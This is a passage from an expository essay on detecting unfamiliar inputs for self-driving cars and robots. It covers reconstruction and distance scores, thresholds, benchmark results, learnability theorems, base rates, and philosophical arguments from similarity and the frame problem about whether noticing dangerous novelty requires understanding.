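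A detector can also measure reconstruction error, which requires no probabilities. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image through a narrow layer and then tries to rebuild it. *An Outlier Exposure Approach to Improve Visual Anomaly Detection Performance* (2022) describes one for mobile robots that compresses a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels (12,288 numbers) into 128 numbers. The score is the average squared difference between the original and the rebuilt image. Because the network has learned to compress only familiar scenes, it should rebuild an unfamiliar object such as a horse badly.

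An autoencoder sometimes rebuilds unfamiliar inputs well, so reconstruction error alone can miss them. In *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018) trained an autoencoder only on handwritten zeros, and it rebuilt some other digits more accurately than about half of the zeros in the test set. A wider middle layer can make this worse because a network with enough room can copy its input. The researchers usually improved detection by combining the reconstruction error with the Mahalanobis distance of the compressed image from the training average.

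### From a score to a halt

Engineers usually set the threshold with familiar data only, since they cannot collect examples of everything unfamiliar. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes how to do this with nearest-neighbour distances. Engineers choose the share α of false alarms they will accept, compute the distance for each of n familiar images, sort the distances in ascending order, and use the one at position n(1 − α) as the threshold. With 10,000 images and α = 5 percent, the threshold is the 9,500th distance. This fixes the false-alarm rate as long as later familiar images resemble the ones used to set the threshold, but the rate of misses remains unknown.

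A false-alarm rate of 5 percent per image is far too high for a car, because a detector that scored ten images a second would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average. The car could wait for several flags in a row before stopping, but successive inputs on a drive resemble each other, as Sinha and colleagues point out, so false alarms and misses both tend to come in runs. The right threshold also depends on how bad a halt is compared with a miss.

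To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a more unfamiliar score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Suppose four familiar images have distances of 1, 2, 3 and 8, and four unfamiliar ones have distances of 5, 9, 13 and 20. The unfamiliar image has the larger distance in 15 of the 16 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 15/16, or about 94 percent. Guessing gives 50 percent. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a detector can do well even if it is too confident on unfamiliar inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier had an average confidence of 91 percent on random noise, but its AUROC was still 90 percent because its confidence on most real digits was even higher.

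The false-alarm rate at 95 percent detection is the share of familiar images a detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95 percent of unfamiliar ones. If it flags 190 of 200 unfamiliar images and 1,500 of 10,000 familiar ones, the rate is 15 percent. Papers often report a figure called FPR95, which sounds the same but may instead measure missed unfamiliar images. Liu and colleagues set the threshold so that 95 percent of familiar images pass, then count the unfamiliar images that also pass. By that measure, replacing softmax confidence with the energy score in one classifier reduced misses from 51 to 33 percent, averaged over six test sets. Out of 1,000 familiar and 1,000 unfamiliar images, the energy-score detector would raise 50 false alarms and miss about 330 unfamiliar images.

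### Unfamiliar inputs, wrong predictions and bad plans

These figures measure how well a detector recognizes inputs from another source. An engineer might prefer a flag when the prediction is likely to be wrong or the vehicle's plan is likely to end badly. Hendrycks and Gimpel treat wrong predictions and unfamiliar inputs as separate problems, though they use the same score for both. Sinha and colleagues also consider the effect on the whole robot. Unfamiliar inputs, wrong predictions and bad outcomes for the robot can occur in almost any combination.

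| Scene | Input unlike the training data? | Prediction wrong? | Plan likely to end badly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A horse in a fenced field, labelled "cyclist" | Yes | Yes | No |
| A cyclist in a carnival costume, labelled "cyclist" | Yes | No | No |
| A person wheeling a bicycle; the car leaves plenty of room | No | Perhaps | No |
| A cyclist, labelled correctly; the car is about to brake on invisible ice | No | No | Yes |
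| A horse in the lane, labelled "cyclist"; the car is about to pass close by | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A perfect detector of unfamiliar images would stop the car for the horse in the field and for the carnival costume, but would let it slide on the ice. A test of novelty detection would count both stops as successes, though they are false alarms for the passenger. Softmax confidence is aimed more at detecting wrong predictions, so it tends to flag the person with the bicycle, even though the car has already left them enough room. A score that uses only the image doesn't account for what the car is about to do, so it can't use that information to distinguish the horse in the field from the horse in the lane.

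Engineers can train a second network on past failures to predict bad outcomes directly. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) surveys such monitors. Researchers trained one monitor on a small drone's camera images, and the apparent motion in them, to predict when the drone would fail to navigate safely. Another system granted or denied a robot autonomy at each location according to how well its pedestrian detector had worked there on earlier visits. Both methods need a record of comparable failures, which is hard to collect when the failures are crashes. The location-based method also doesn't work on a street the robot has never visited.

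### Monitors for learned robot policies

Many robots now run on a learned policy, a network that turns camera images and joint positions directly into movements. It has no list of classes, so it has no maximum softmax probability to threshold. Its mistakes also build up over seconds, as when a gripper closes slightly beside a cup and then lifts nothing. Monitors for such policies track a score throughout each attempt at a task.

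Some detectors use the policy's internal features. In 2025, Gu and colleagues introduced SAFE, a small network attached to a vision-language-action model, which is a policy that takes images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Engineers record successful and failed attempts at several tasks, then train the small network to output a failure score at each moment from the policy's features. Failures at different tasks should leave similar traces in those features, which would let SAFE flag failures at tasks it wasn't trained on. SAFE is designed to predict failure directly, but engineers must first record failures to train it.

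FAIL-Detect, which Xu and colleagues introduced the same year, needs data only from successful attempts. At each time step, it condenses what the policy observes and what it plans to do into one score and compares that score with a threshold. The threshold changes over the course of the task, because a score that is normal while the arm reaches for a cup may be a sign of trouble once the arm should be holding it. Engineers set the threshold using conformal prediction. In a simplified version, they record 19 successful attempts and note the largest amount by which the score in each exceeded its usual value for that moment. The monitor then raises an alarm only if the excess in a new attempt is larger than all 19. If a twentieth successful attempt takes place under the same conditions, each of the 20 is equally likely to have the largest excess, so the chance of a false alarm during the whole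 attempt is 1 in 20. This is a much lower rate than 1 in 20 per image, but it doesn't guarantee how many failures the monitor will catch.

Inconsistency over time is another sign that an input may be unfamiliar. Many policies plan a short sequence of movements, carry out part of it and plan again, so successive plans overlap. Suppose one plan moves a gripper 2, 2, 2 and 2 centimetres to the left over four steps, and the next plan moves it 2, 1, −1 and −2 over the same steps. The sum of the squared differences is 0 + 1 + 9 + 16 = 26, and a high sum suggests that the policy is wavering. The sum can also be high because the policy has two good options, such as going round an obstacle on either side, so a well-designed monitor samples many plans each time and compares the two sets. It will still miss a policy that moves steadily towards the wrong cup. Rahman and colleagues describe similar checks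 on perception, in which a monitor raises a flag when a tracked object disappears between frames or when only one of two cameras detects it.

### The Duckiebot braking test

A detector also has to finish its calculation in time to stop the machine. Yuhas, Feng and colleagues (2021) tested a complete system, from camera to brakes, in *Embedded Out-of-Distribution Detection on an Autonomous Robot Platform*. They used a Duckiebot, a small, cheap wheeled robot that follows lanes on a model road. They trained a type of autoencoder on pictures of clear lanes and scored each new image by how unusual its compressed version was. The motors were cut whenever a score exceeded the 80th percentile of the scores for familiar images. The robot then drove toward each of four obstacles ten times, starting 70 centimetres away.

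The robot stopped in time in 35 of the 40 runs, with a median gap of 14.5 centimetres. In all five collisions, the camera had captured an image that scored above the threshold before the robot reached the obstacle, but the detector produced the score too late for the robot to stop. The detector shared a small processor with the rest of the software, and its last two calculations before each collision took longer than usual, up to 1.3 seconds. These five runs would count as correct detections by the usual metrics.

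Yuhas and colleagues defined familiar images as those with a clear lane, so in their test an unfamiliar image always meant a blocked lane. The robot's lane-following software was conventional, so it had no training data for an image to differ from. The detector therefore worked as an obstacle alarm, and the test did not show how it would treat something new but harmless, such as a poster beside the track. The researchers also used their recordings to simulate other thresholds. A lower threshold would have prevented some of the collisions, but also stopped the robot more often while the obstacle was still too far away to matter.

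## How reliable the detectors are

The Duckiebot encountered only one kind of unfamiliar image, a lane with something in it. A street has many more kinds, and a detector's score depends heavily on which ones a tester picks. Researchers distinguish far novelty, such as a handwritten digit shown to an animal classifier, from near novelty, such as a bird species missing from a training set of other birds.

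### Near and far novelty on the benchmarks

In 2023, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, compared about 40 methods under common rules. Their largest test used ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, as the familiar data. The near-novelty images came from two sets, one with 49,000 photographs from 980 other classes (SSB-hard) and one with 5,879 hand-picked photographs (NINCO). The far-novelty images included nature photographs and surface textures. These are some of the AUROCs for ResNet-50, a standard image classifier:

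| Detector | Near novelty | Far novelty |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Energy score | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Nearest neighbours | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| ASH, which trims the network's internal activations before scoring | 78.2 | 95.7 |

Guessing gives 50, so the Mahalanobis distance was almost useless for near novelty here. Part of the gap between the columns exists because Zhang and colleagues sorted the ImageNet test sets by how well detectors did on them. They did this because, with 1,000 varied classes, it is hard to say which new classes are close to the old ones. For CIFAR-100, a smaller collection, they sorted by content, and the results suggest that images that look very different to a person aren't always easier to detect as new. Softmax confidence did slightly better on near novelty (80.3) than on far novelty (77.8), which included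 handwritten digits.

The same study tested familiar objects that looked different from usual, such as drawings and blurred photographs. When these were counted as familiar, near-novelty AUROC fell by more than 10 points for most methods, and from 76 to 61 for softmax confidence. The detectors tended to flag a blurry photograph of a dog as something new. For a car, the equivalent would be false alarms at dusk or in drizzle.

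Those scores are three years old, and many newer detectors use vision-language models such as CLIP, which learn from images paired with text. These detectors can compare an image with the names of the familiar classes, and sometimes with a long list of other names. They still have difficulty with near novelty. *TINS* (2026) reports AUROCs of 81.4 on SSB-hard and 83.9 on NINCO, and *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports 80.2 and 84.2. Both average between 82 and 83, close to the best near-novelty result in the 2023 comparison, which was 82.2. The 2023 result came from a classifier trained on ImageNet itself, so the comparison is not quite fair to the newer methods.

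Better scores can also be misleading. *ClusterMine* (2025) notes that about 60 percent of Places, a popular "unfamiliar" test set, overlaps in meaning with the familiar classes. Of the six detectors it compares, the one that scored best on Places scored worst on a hand-checked set with almost no overlap. Evidently, a detector can score well on a test set with this overlap by rejecting inputs it should accept.

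*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, September 2026) avoids this problem with a benchmark built from ImageNet's own labelling mistakes. Annotators checked 2,597 validation photographs that an earlier relabelling project had left without a class, using reverse image search and comparisons with similar classes. They kept the 655 that clearly showed something outside the 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, an aquarium fish, originally labelled as an electric ray. Over half show a close relative of the original label, such as another breed or a sibling species. Because the photographs come from the same collection as the familiar ones, a detector cannot succeed by picking up a difference in source.

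The researchers combined eight trained classifiers with 21 detectors. At a threshold that gave 5 percent false alarms, the best combination missed 64.4 percent of the unfamiliar photographs. Even with vision-language models included, every combination in the study missed at least 51 percent. People had already misjudged these photographs once, so they are harder than typical novelty. For the classifier that did best across benchmarks, the miss rate on these photographs was 3.8 times its miss rate on NINCO. People also found the boundary difficult to judge. The new annotators found a valid ImageNet object in 197 of the 474 photographs that the earlier project had placed outside every class.

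A detector that wins a benchmark may also do badly on an operator's own images. In *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) tested seven vision-language detectors on 17 sets of familiar images. With CLIP, every detector missed at least 89 percent of unfamiliar images on at least one set.

Most detectors make unequal use of two signals: how strongly an image matches its best class name, and how far that match stands out from the rest. On a set of bird photographs, the first signal worked much better. A detector based on it missed 2 percent of unfamiliar images, while a softmax detector, which discards it, missed 23 percent. On ImageNet, the second signal was more useful. Using a list of other nouns reduced misses by 13.1 points on ImageNet but increased them by 38.4 points on handwritten digits. Combining the two signals lowered the softmax detector's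 average miss rate from 42.6 to 30.5 percent.

### Why high likelihood does not mean familiar

Generative models can also fail to recognize novelty, even though they do more than separate classes. In 2019, Nalisnick and colleagues reported that a model trained on photographs can assign a higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to photographs like those in its training set. Ren and colleagues attributed this failure to image backgrounds.

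The same thing can happen without any background, even when a model describes the familiar data perfectly. Suppose each familiar input consists of 1,000 independent numbers with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Apart from a constant, the log-likelihood of an input x is

log p(x) = −½ (x₁² + x₂² + … + x₁₀₀₀²).

The squares add up to about 1,000 for a familiar input, so its log-likelihood is about −500. If another source produces numbers with the same average but half the spread, their squares add up to only about 250. Their log-likelihood is then about −125, so they are rated as more familiar than the inputs that really are familiar. The density is highest where all the numbers are 0, but a thousand random numbers are almost never all close to 0. Images of house numbers vary less than photographs of animals, so they may also fall where the density is high but familiar images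 are rare.

A typicality score would catch the second source. Whether this account fits real images is disputed. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) report in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that Lily Zhang and colleagues (2021) found it implausible and argued that small errors in the estimated densities are enough to cause the failures.

Correcting those errors would still not guarantee good detection. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which each input is a single number. Familiar values average 0 and unfamiliar values average 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A correct model of the familiar data flags values far from 0 in either direction, so it scores −2 and 2 the same, though −2 is almost certainly familiar. Its AUROC is about 86 percent. A model that wrongly places the familiar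 average at an enormous negative number ranks larger values as less familiar, and its AUROC is about 92 percent, the best possible in this example. Good detection depends on how likely an input is under the unfamiliar source compared with the familiar one, and familiar data alone cannot show how likely it is under the unfamiliar source.

### What the learnability theorems rule out

Fang and colleagues ask when any method at all could learn detection from familiar data alone. In their setting, a learner receives n labelled familiar examples and produces a rule h, which classifies familiar inputs and flags unfamiliar ones. At test time an unknown share α of the inputs is unfamiliar, so the rule's risk is

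R(h) = (1 − α) R_in(h) + α R_out(h).

R_in is the average loss on familiar inputs, including false alarms, and R_out is the average loss from misses. Detection is learnable if a single algorithm approaches the lowest achievable risk as n grows, for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar sources under consideration and every value of α.

A necessary condition is that

min R(h) = (1 − α) min R_in(h) + α min R_out(h),

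where each minimum is over all the rules the learner can choose from. In words, the learner must not have to trade one kind of error against the other.

This condition fails when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. Suppose images of an open gap in traffic make up 20 percent of the familiar data. The same images make up 30 percent of the unfamiliar data, because police are sometimes holding traffic back outside the camera's view. Accepting everything produces no false alarms and flagging everything produces no misses, so the right-hand side is zero if we ignore mistakes between familiar classes. But every rule must accept or flag the gap images. Accepting them gives an error rate of 0.3α, and flagging them gives 0.2(1 − α), so the left-hand side is above zero. Accepting is better if α is below 0.4, and flagging is better if it is above. Collecting more familiar data doesn't help, because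 they contain no information about α or the 30 percent.

Fang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can learn detection for every possible pair of sources, unless the available rules all flag the same inputs, which leaves nothing to learn. They also prove that when there are infinitely many possible inputs, ruling out overlap between the sources is not enough to make detection learnable with rules of limited complexity, which include ordinary neural networks. Unfamiliar inputs can still lie in the gaps between training examples, arbitrarily close to them.

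Several restrictions make detection learnable again. One is that the number of possible inputs is finite and the network is large enough. Training can then, in principle, cover every familiar input, and the detector can flag the rest. Digital images are finite in number, but there are 256¹²²⁸⁸ possible colour images of 64 by 64 pixels, too many for this to help in practice. Another restriction is that there are only finitely many familiar distributions and that, for each one, a single rule is nearly the best possible both on the familiar inputs and on inputs from every unfamiliar source that might accompany them.

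The most useful restriction for engineers is that every unfamiliar input lies more than some distance τ from all familiar ones. If the inputs also stay within a bounded region, a nearest-neighbour detector becomes reliable with enough data. The restriction fits far novelty well. With near novelty, familiar and unfamiliar inputs may overlap, and Fang and colleagues call the feasibility of detecting it an open question.

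Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, make the theory less bleak by distinguishing two kinds of learnability. Detection is uniformly learnable if an engineer can state in advance how many examples will suffice for every pair of sources. It is non-uniformly learnable if the algorithm always finishes and succeeds, but the number of examples it needs depends on the source.

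When a gap of τ separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs, a simple algorithm accepts an input only if it lies within τ of a training example. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms disappear as examples fill the familiar region. The number of examples needed is unknown in advance because the region could be any size, so the learning is non-uniform. It becomes uniform if the region's width has a known limit. Garov and Chaudhuri also show that without a guaranteed gap, the absence of overlap does not ensure even non-uniform learnability, which disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues.

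A guarantee of this kind can still require far too much data. Dividing a square 10τ wide into cells τ wide gives 100 cells, but doing the same in a hundred dimensions gives 10¹⁰⁰. Real images occupy only a small part of such a space, and Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may work in practice because real data have convenient properties like this and are not the worst case. The theorems show that a detector's makers must assume something about what unfamiliar inputs will look like before they can promise anything about misses, though not that a given detector will fail on a given street.

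### Whether detectors answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by looking at what classifiers learn. They trained one on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The dogs' features were nearly the same as the cats', and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 53.7 percent. They argue that feature-based detectors measure whether an input's features are unusual, and logit-based detectors measure whether the classifier is unsure which familiar label to assign, but neither tests whether the input comes from outside the training distribution.

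The second mismatch also causes false alarms. A photograph of a desk with a keyboard and a mouse could correctly be labeled as either, so the classifier is unsure about it even though nothing in it is new. When Li and colleagues tested how well logit-based detectors separate familiar photographs like this from unfamiliar ones, the AUROC was only about 60 percent.

One experiment tested how much of the problem lies in the features by training a linear classifier directly on familiar and unfamiliar examples, which no real detector would have. Even with the features of a very large model, the classifier's AUROC on a near-novelty test was more than 5 points below perfect. Selecting the most relevant features improved detection with the Mahalanobis distance by over 10 points on average, but those features differed from one unfamiliar set to the next, so nobody could choose them in advance.

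The usual remedies helped only partly. Training on unrelated images improved detection on most tests, but it reduced accuracy by more than 10 percent on familiar objects whose appearance had changed. Ensembles detect novelty through disagreement among their members, which arises because limited data leave room for different answers. Training on more data of familiar kinds therefore makes the members disagree less, even about things none of them has seen. Adding an "anything else" class worked only for things similar to its examples. A classifier of keyboards and porcupines, given cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else", recognized bottles and cans as unfamiliar but did poorly on hamsters and mice.

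Engineers could accept all these results and still think the criticism is misplaced, because a car has to determine only whether its next move is safe, not where an image came from. If dogs are a new class and the car classifies one as a cat, it has missed the new class, but it should brake for either animal. Features that make no difference to the classifier often won't affect the right action either. Also, the error that Li and colleagues call irreducible is the error of a linear classifier on fixed features, so a more flexible detector might do better. They agree that larger models trained on more data generally improve detection.

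This reply works only when familiar and unfamiliar things that look alike to the network call for the same action. Training on ordinary traffic does little to teach a model the difference between an open gap and one that an officer is holding, just as training on aeroplanes, cats and trucks did little to teach the classifier about dogs. Engineers can train the model on that difference once they know about it, but this doesn't help with cases they haven't anticipated.

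### Rare novelty and the share of flags that are real

Benchmarks usually contain thousands of unfamiliar images, but on the road dangerous novelty is rare. Suppose one scene in 10,000 is truly novel, and a detector catches 95 percent of novel scenes with false alarms on only 1 percent of the others. That is far better than the near-novelty results above. In a million scenes, 100 are novel and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 1 percent of the 999,900 familiar scenes, or 9,999. The share of flags that are real is

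95 / (95 + 9,999) = 0.94 percent,

or fewer than 1 in 100. For half the flags to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500. With 51 percent misses and 5 percent false alarms, the best that any combination managed on the mislabelled ImageNet photographs, only about 1 flag in 1,000 would be real.

The absence of a flag is more informative. The detector leaves about 990,000 scenes unflagged, and only 5 of them are novel, so an unflagged scene has about a 1 in 198,000 chance of being novel, compared with 1 in 10,000 for scenes overall. The reliability of a flag also depends on the place. Near planned roadworks, where perhaps one scene in 100 is novel, 49 percent of the same detector's flags would be correct. Engineers can therefore get more out of a mediocre detector by giving it data on where novel scenes are likely.

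Requiring several flags before the car reacts can help a lot, but only if the errors are independent. The table shows the results for a million scenes under different assumptions.

| When the car reacts | Real alarms | False alarms | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flag | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Two frames in a row, independent errors | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| Three frames in a row, independent errors | 86 | 1 | 99% |
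| Three frames in a row, but half the false alarms have a lasting cause | 86 | 5,000 | 1.7% |
| Camera and laser both flag, but share a tenth of their false alarms | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |

Errors on a drive tend to come in runs, so the fourth row is closer to reality than the third. The car also keeps moving during the wait, and at 65 mph it travels almost 9 metres in 0.3 seconds.

Using two kinds of sensor makes shared weaknesses less likely. Glare can disrupt a camera without affecting a laser scanner, so reacting only when both sensors flag a scene removes many false alarms, but it also misses dangers that only one sensor can detect. Reacting when either sensor flags a scene misses fewer dangers but can produce up to twice as many false alarms. Neither rule helps when a scene has ordinary shapes and colours but a new meaning, because both sensors then record something familiar.

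Alarms from monitors for robot policies are more likely to be real, since robots that handle objects can fail often. Suppose an arm fails in 20 of 100 attempts, and a monitor catches 16 of the failures. If it also raises a false alarm in 1 of every 20 successful attempts, the rate used to set FAIL-Detect's conformal threshold in the earlier example, it adds only 4 false alarms. Four in five alarms are then real. Many detectors that catch failures at least as well would still be useless on a road, where failures are rarer.

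That false-alarm rate may not hold on a new task, where even a successful attempt may score as unusual. If the monitor raised false alarms in 24 of the 80 successes and still caught 16 failures, only 40 percent of its alarms would be real. Testing whether SAFE avoids this problem requires leaving whole tasks out of training and counting misses and false alarms on those tasks separately. Otherwise, good results on new attempts at old tasks can hide poor results on new tasks.

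## Whether noticing novelty already takes understanding

Better features or more data could lower the detectors' error rates, but one objection to the strategy would remain. According to this objection, a machine can pick out dangerous novelty only if it already understands the situation, so the strategy depends on the very ability it sets out to replace. The argument has four steps:

A. Every situation is new in some respect.

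B. Only novelty that changes which action is right matters for safety.

C. To tell which novelty does that, a machine needs a model of what its actions would lead to.

D. Having such a model is what understanding amounts to.

Conclusion: a machine that notices dangerous novelty must already understand its situation, so noticing cannot stand in for understanding.

If this argument is sound, premise 1 of the strategy is false. Step B only explains what makes novelty dangerous. Step D is close to the definition of understanding, although understanding also draws on general knowledge, which a narrow model of ordinary traffic might not use. Most of the dispute is about step C. Step A makes step C matter, because if new situations were rare, a machine could stop at all of them.

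### Similarity and the ugly duckling

A street is one example of step A, since its light, parked cars and pedestrians are never quite the same twice. Sinha and colleagues treat every home in which a household robot works as a departure from its training conditions, because pans and clothing styles differ between households and countries. A theorem in a 1969 book by Satosi Watanabe, a physicist who worked on pattern recognition, complicates the obvious reply that most new scenes are still very similar to old ones and that a detector can measure how similar. He named it after the ugly duckling because, under a simple way of counting shared properties, it implies that an ugly duckling and a swan are as similar as two swans.

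Suppose the world contains only three scenes, each with a gap in the traffic. Scene M is on a Monday and scene T on a Tuesday, both in ordinary traffic. Scene P is also on a Tuesday, but an officer is holding the traffic back. If every way of grouping the scenes counts as a property, there are seven:

| Property | M | T | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is on a Monday | Yes | No | No |
| Is on a Tuesday and has no officer | No | Yes | No |
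| Has an officer | No | No | Yes |
| Has no officer | Yes | Yes | No |
| Is on a Tuesday | No | Yes | Yes |
| Is on a Monday or has an officer | Yes | No | Yes |
| Has a gap in the traffic | Yes | Yes | Yes |

M and T share two properties, as do T and P, and M and P. By this count, the police gap is exactly as similar to each ordinary gap as the ordinary gaps are to each other. The same is true for any number of scenes, n. A shared property corresponds to a group that contains both scenes, and each of the other n − 2 scenes can be in the group or out of it, so every pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² properties. With ten scenes, every pair shares 256 of the 1,023 properties. The philosopher Nelson Goodman gives the same count in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972).

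In *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, Blumson examines several ways to exclude properties that one might not consider real, such as "is on a Monday or has an officer", and argues that they fail. For example, if only the most specific possible descriptions count, no two different things have anything in common. A detector that worked this way would look for exact pixel-by-pixel matches and flag every image as new. Blumson instead weights properties by how natural or important they are.

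Weights solve the problem. If "has no officer" has a weight of 10, "is on a Tuesday" has a weight of 1 and the rest have 0, then the pair M and T scores 10, T and P scores 1, and M and P scores 0. The difference in police presence stands out. But someone who sweeps the street on Tuesdays might swap the two weights, and then the Monday scene would be the odd one out.

Goodman doubts that any fixed set of weights will work, because importance varies "with every shift of context and interest". He imagines a glass of water, a glass of hydrochloric acid, which is also colourless, and a glass of water with a drop of red dye. The first two look most alike, but a thirsty person should group the first with the third. A detector trained on pictures of clear drinks would raise a false alarm about the red water and miss the acid.

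Detectors get their weights from training, which favours whatever helped with the original task. More data of the same kind may not correct bad weights. Goodman points out that the future always resembles the past in some way, since any new point on a graph lies on some curve through all the earlier ones. A million ordinary gaps fit both "drive into open gaps" and "drive into open gaps unless an officer is holding them" equally well. Watanabe's *Epistemological Relativity* (1986) covers such cases with one general theorem, using as examples the ugly duckling and Goodman's "grue" emerald, where "grue" means green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise.

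The theorem proves that the weights must come from somewhere, but not that the machine itself has to understand anything. According to 37steps, a website about pattern recognition, somebody with a good idea of which features to use has to choose them. That person can do so years before the machine encounters a situation, as the designers of the railway relay did. Step C therefore depends on whether weights chosen in advance still work in situations that nobody foresaw.

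### The frame problem

Sorting what matters from what doesn't is also central to the frame problem in artificial intelligence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* traces the name to a logic puzzle from 1969, when McCarthy and Hayes wanted to describe what an action changes without also listing everything it leaves unchanged. A program that tracks 50 aspects of a street and can carry out 20 manoeuvres might need 1,000 statements, most of them as trivial as "changing lanes does not change the colour of the traffic light".

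Daniel Dennett explains a wider version of the problem with three robots in *Cognitive Wheels* (1984). The first robot's spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on it too. The robot has that information but fails to infer that moving the wagon will also move the bomb. Its designers then build a robot that deduces the side effects of its plans. The bomb goes off while this robot is still working through them, just after it has proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. A third robot labels side effects as relevant or irrelevant. It sits outside the room, adding thousands of irrelevant ones to a list of things to ignore, until the bomb explodes.

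A detector of dangerous novelty has much the same job as the third robot, except that it has to sort the differences between this street and earlier ones. Wheeler's *Cognition in Context* (2008) describes the frame problem as the difficulty of explaining how a system without magic can be sensitive to relevance that depends on context. If noticing dangerous novelty requires that sensitivity in full, step C is correct.

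Dennett also connects noticing with expectation. A robot that makes midnight snacks should be surprised if the mayonnaise is as hard as concrete or if its glass is stuck to the shelf. He points out that surprise requires having expected something else, and expecting the right thing takes a lot of information about the world.

Dennett considers a less demanding method, in which programmers give a machine a stock of typical situations and the machine looks for departures from them. The programmers decide beforehand which departures matter, so the machine doesn't have to work out consequences. Dennett objects that these systems misread a situation when events don't go as the programmers expected, and then cannot recover gracefully. A machine that only has to stop doesn't need most of that ability to recover, but it still has to read the situation correctly. A car that mistakes a police gap for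 an ordinary one detects no departure to react to.

Dennett had in mind programs that reasoned with explicit rules and statements. A trained network doesn't list side effects one by one, so it won't run out of time as the third robot did. But it learns to ignore whatever made no difference in training, which may include something that matters now.

### Costumes, cement, billboards and lorries

How much a machine has to understand varies a lot from case to case. In the table, "meaning" refers to what a thing is for or what it will do, not what it looks like.

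| Case | Do the pixels look unusual? | Are the object classes right? | What reveals the danger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person in a dinosaur costume at the kerb | Yes | Perhaps not | The pixels |
| A familiar street with a strip of wet cement | Barely | Yes: "road" | Meaning, unless cones mark the strip |
| A stop sign printed on a billboard | No | Yes: "stop sign" | Meaning |
| A lorry carrying traffic lights | Not much | Yes: "lorry", "traffic light" | Meaning, or the fact that the lights are moving |

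The pedestrian in the dinosaur costume is the easiest case. The car should give that person as much room as any other pedestrian, and it can do so by following a rule to give room to anything large that might move, whether or not it detects a person inside.

Wet cement is harder to recognize as novel because it looks much like the dry surface around it. Shadows and rain change a surface's appearance more, so a detector that flagged wet cement on appearance alone would also flag many harmless patches. A person treats the patch differently because they know a car would sink into it. Engineers could add "wet cement" to the list of classes, but only after somebody had thought of it.

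*Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) recounts reports of Tesla cars braking for pictures of stop signs on roadside billboards. In another reported case, the driver-assistance system disengaged behind a truck carrying traffic lights, and the car's display showed a stream of lights passing through the car. The researchers call such cases semantic anomalies, meaning unusual combinations of individually familiar things. They note that the object detector was arguably right each time, since the objects were in fact traffic lights and images of stop signs.

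They rebuilt these cases in a driving simulator and added a third kind, in which something strange appeared in the next lane, such as an elephant or a boat. Two conventional detectors scored the camera images twice a second. One, SCOD, estimates the object detector's uncertainty due to gaps in its training. The second measures each image's Mahalanobis distance from images of ordinary drives. The researchers set both thresholds to flag 5 percent of observations on ordinary drives. Below, a false alarm is a flag on a test drive when no anomaly was in view.

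| Anomaly | SCOD: caught | SCOD: false alarms | Mahalanobis: caught | Mahalanobis: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign on a billboard | 2 of 16 | 11% | 5 of 16 | 30% |
| Traffic lights on a lorry | 12 of 19 | 3% | 9 of 19 | 23% |
| Strange object | 1 of 15 | 11% | 10 of 15 | 50% |

Even these catches overstate how well the detectors performed, because one flag at any time while the anomaly was in view counted as a catch, whereas false alarms counted separately for each observation. A detector that flagged 5 percent of observations at random would catch 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40 percent of anomalies that stayed in view for ten observations, or five seconds. The results therefore give no sign that either detector beat chance on the billboards.

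SCOD did better on the lorries, but apparently by luck. The researchers had used a model of Tesla's angular Cybertruck, which the car's vision software often failed to detect, so the anomaly tended to coincide with an ordinary perception error. In an example of step A, the Mahalanobis detector's false alarms rose far above 5 percent on the test drives, probably because the scenery differed from that of the drives used to set its threshold. A third monitor, built around a language model that could draw on general knowledge, caught 46 of the 50 anomalies.

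In the simulations, the anomalies also made the car stop in unsafe places, such as the middle of an intersection or a freeway. No detector could have solved this problem alone, because stopping the car in response to a flag would have caused the same harm. The car should have disregarded the sign and kept driving, which requires knowing what is wrong with the sign.

### Noticing without working out the consequences

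One way for defenders of the strategy to reject step C is to rely on surface signs that tend to accompany danger. Cones often surround wet cement, so a rule to stop for cones protects the car even if nothing in its software represents what cement does to wheels. The car doesn't need a model of the consequences because the engineers who wrote the rule had one. This reply succeeds against step C as stated, but cones also appear stacked on the back of a lorry, and workers sometimes leave wet cement without cones.

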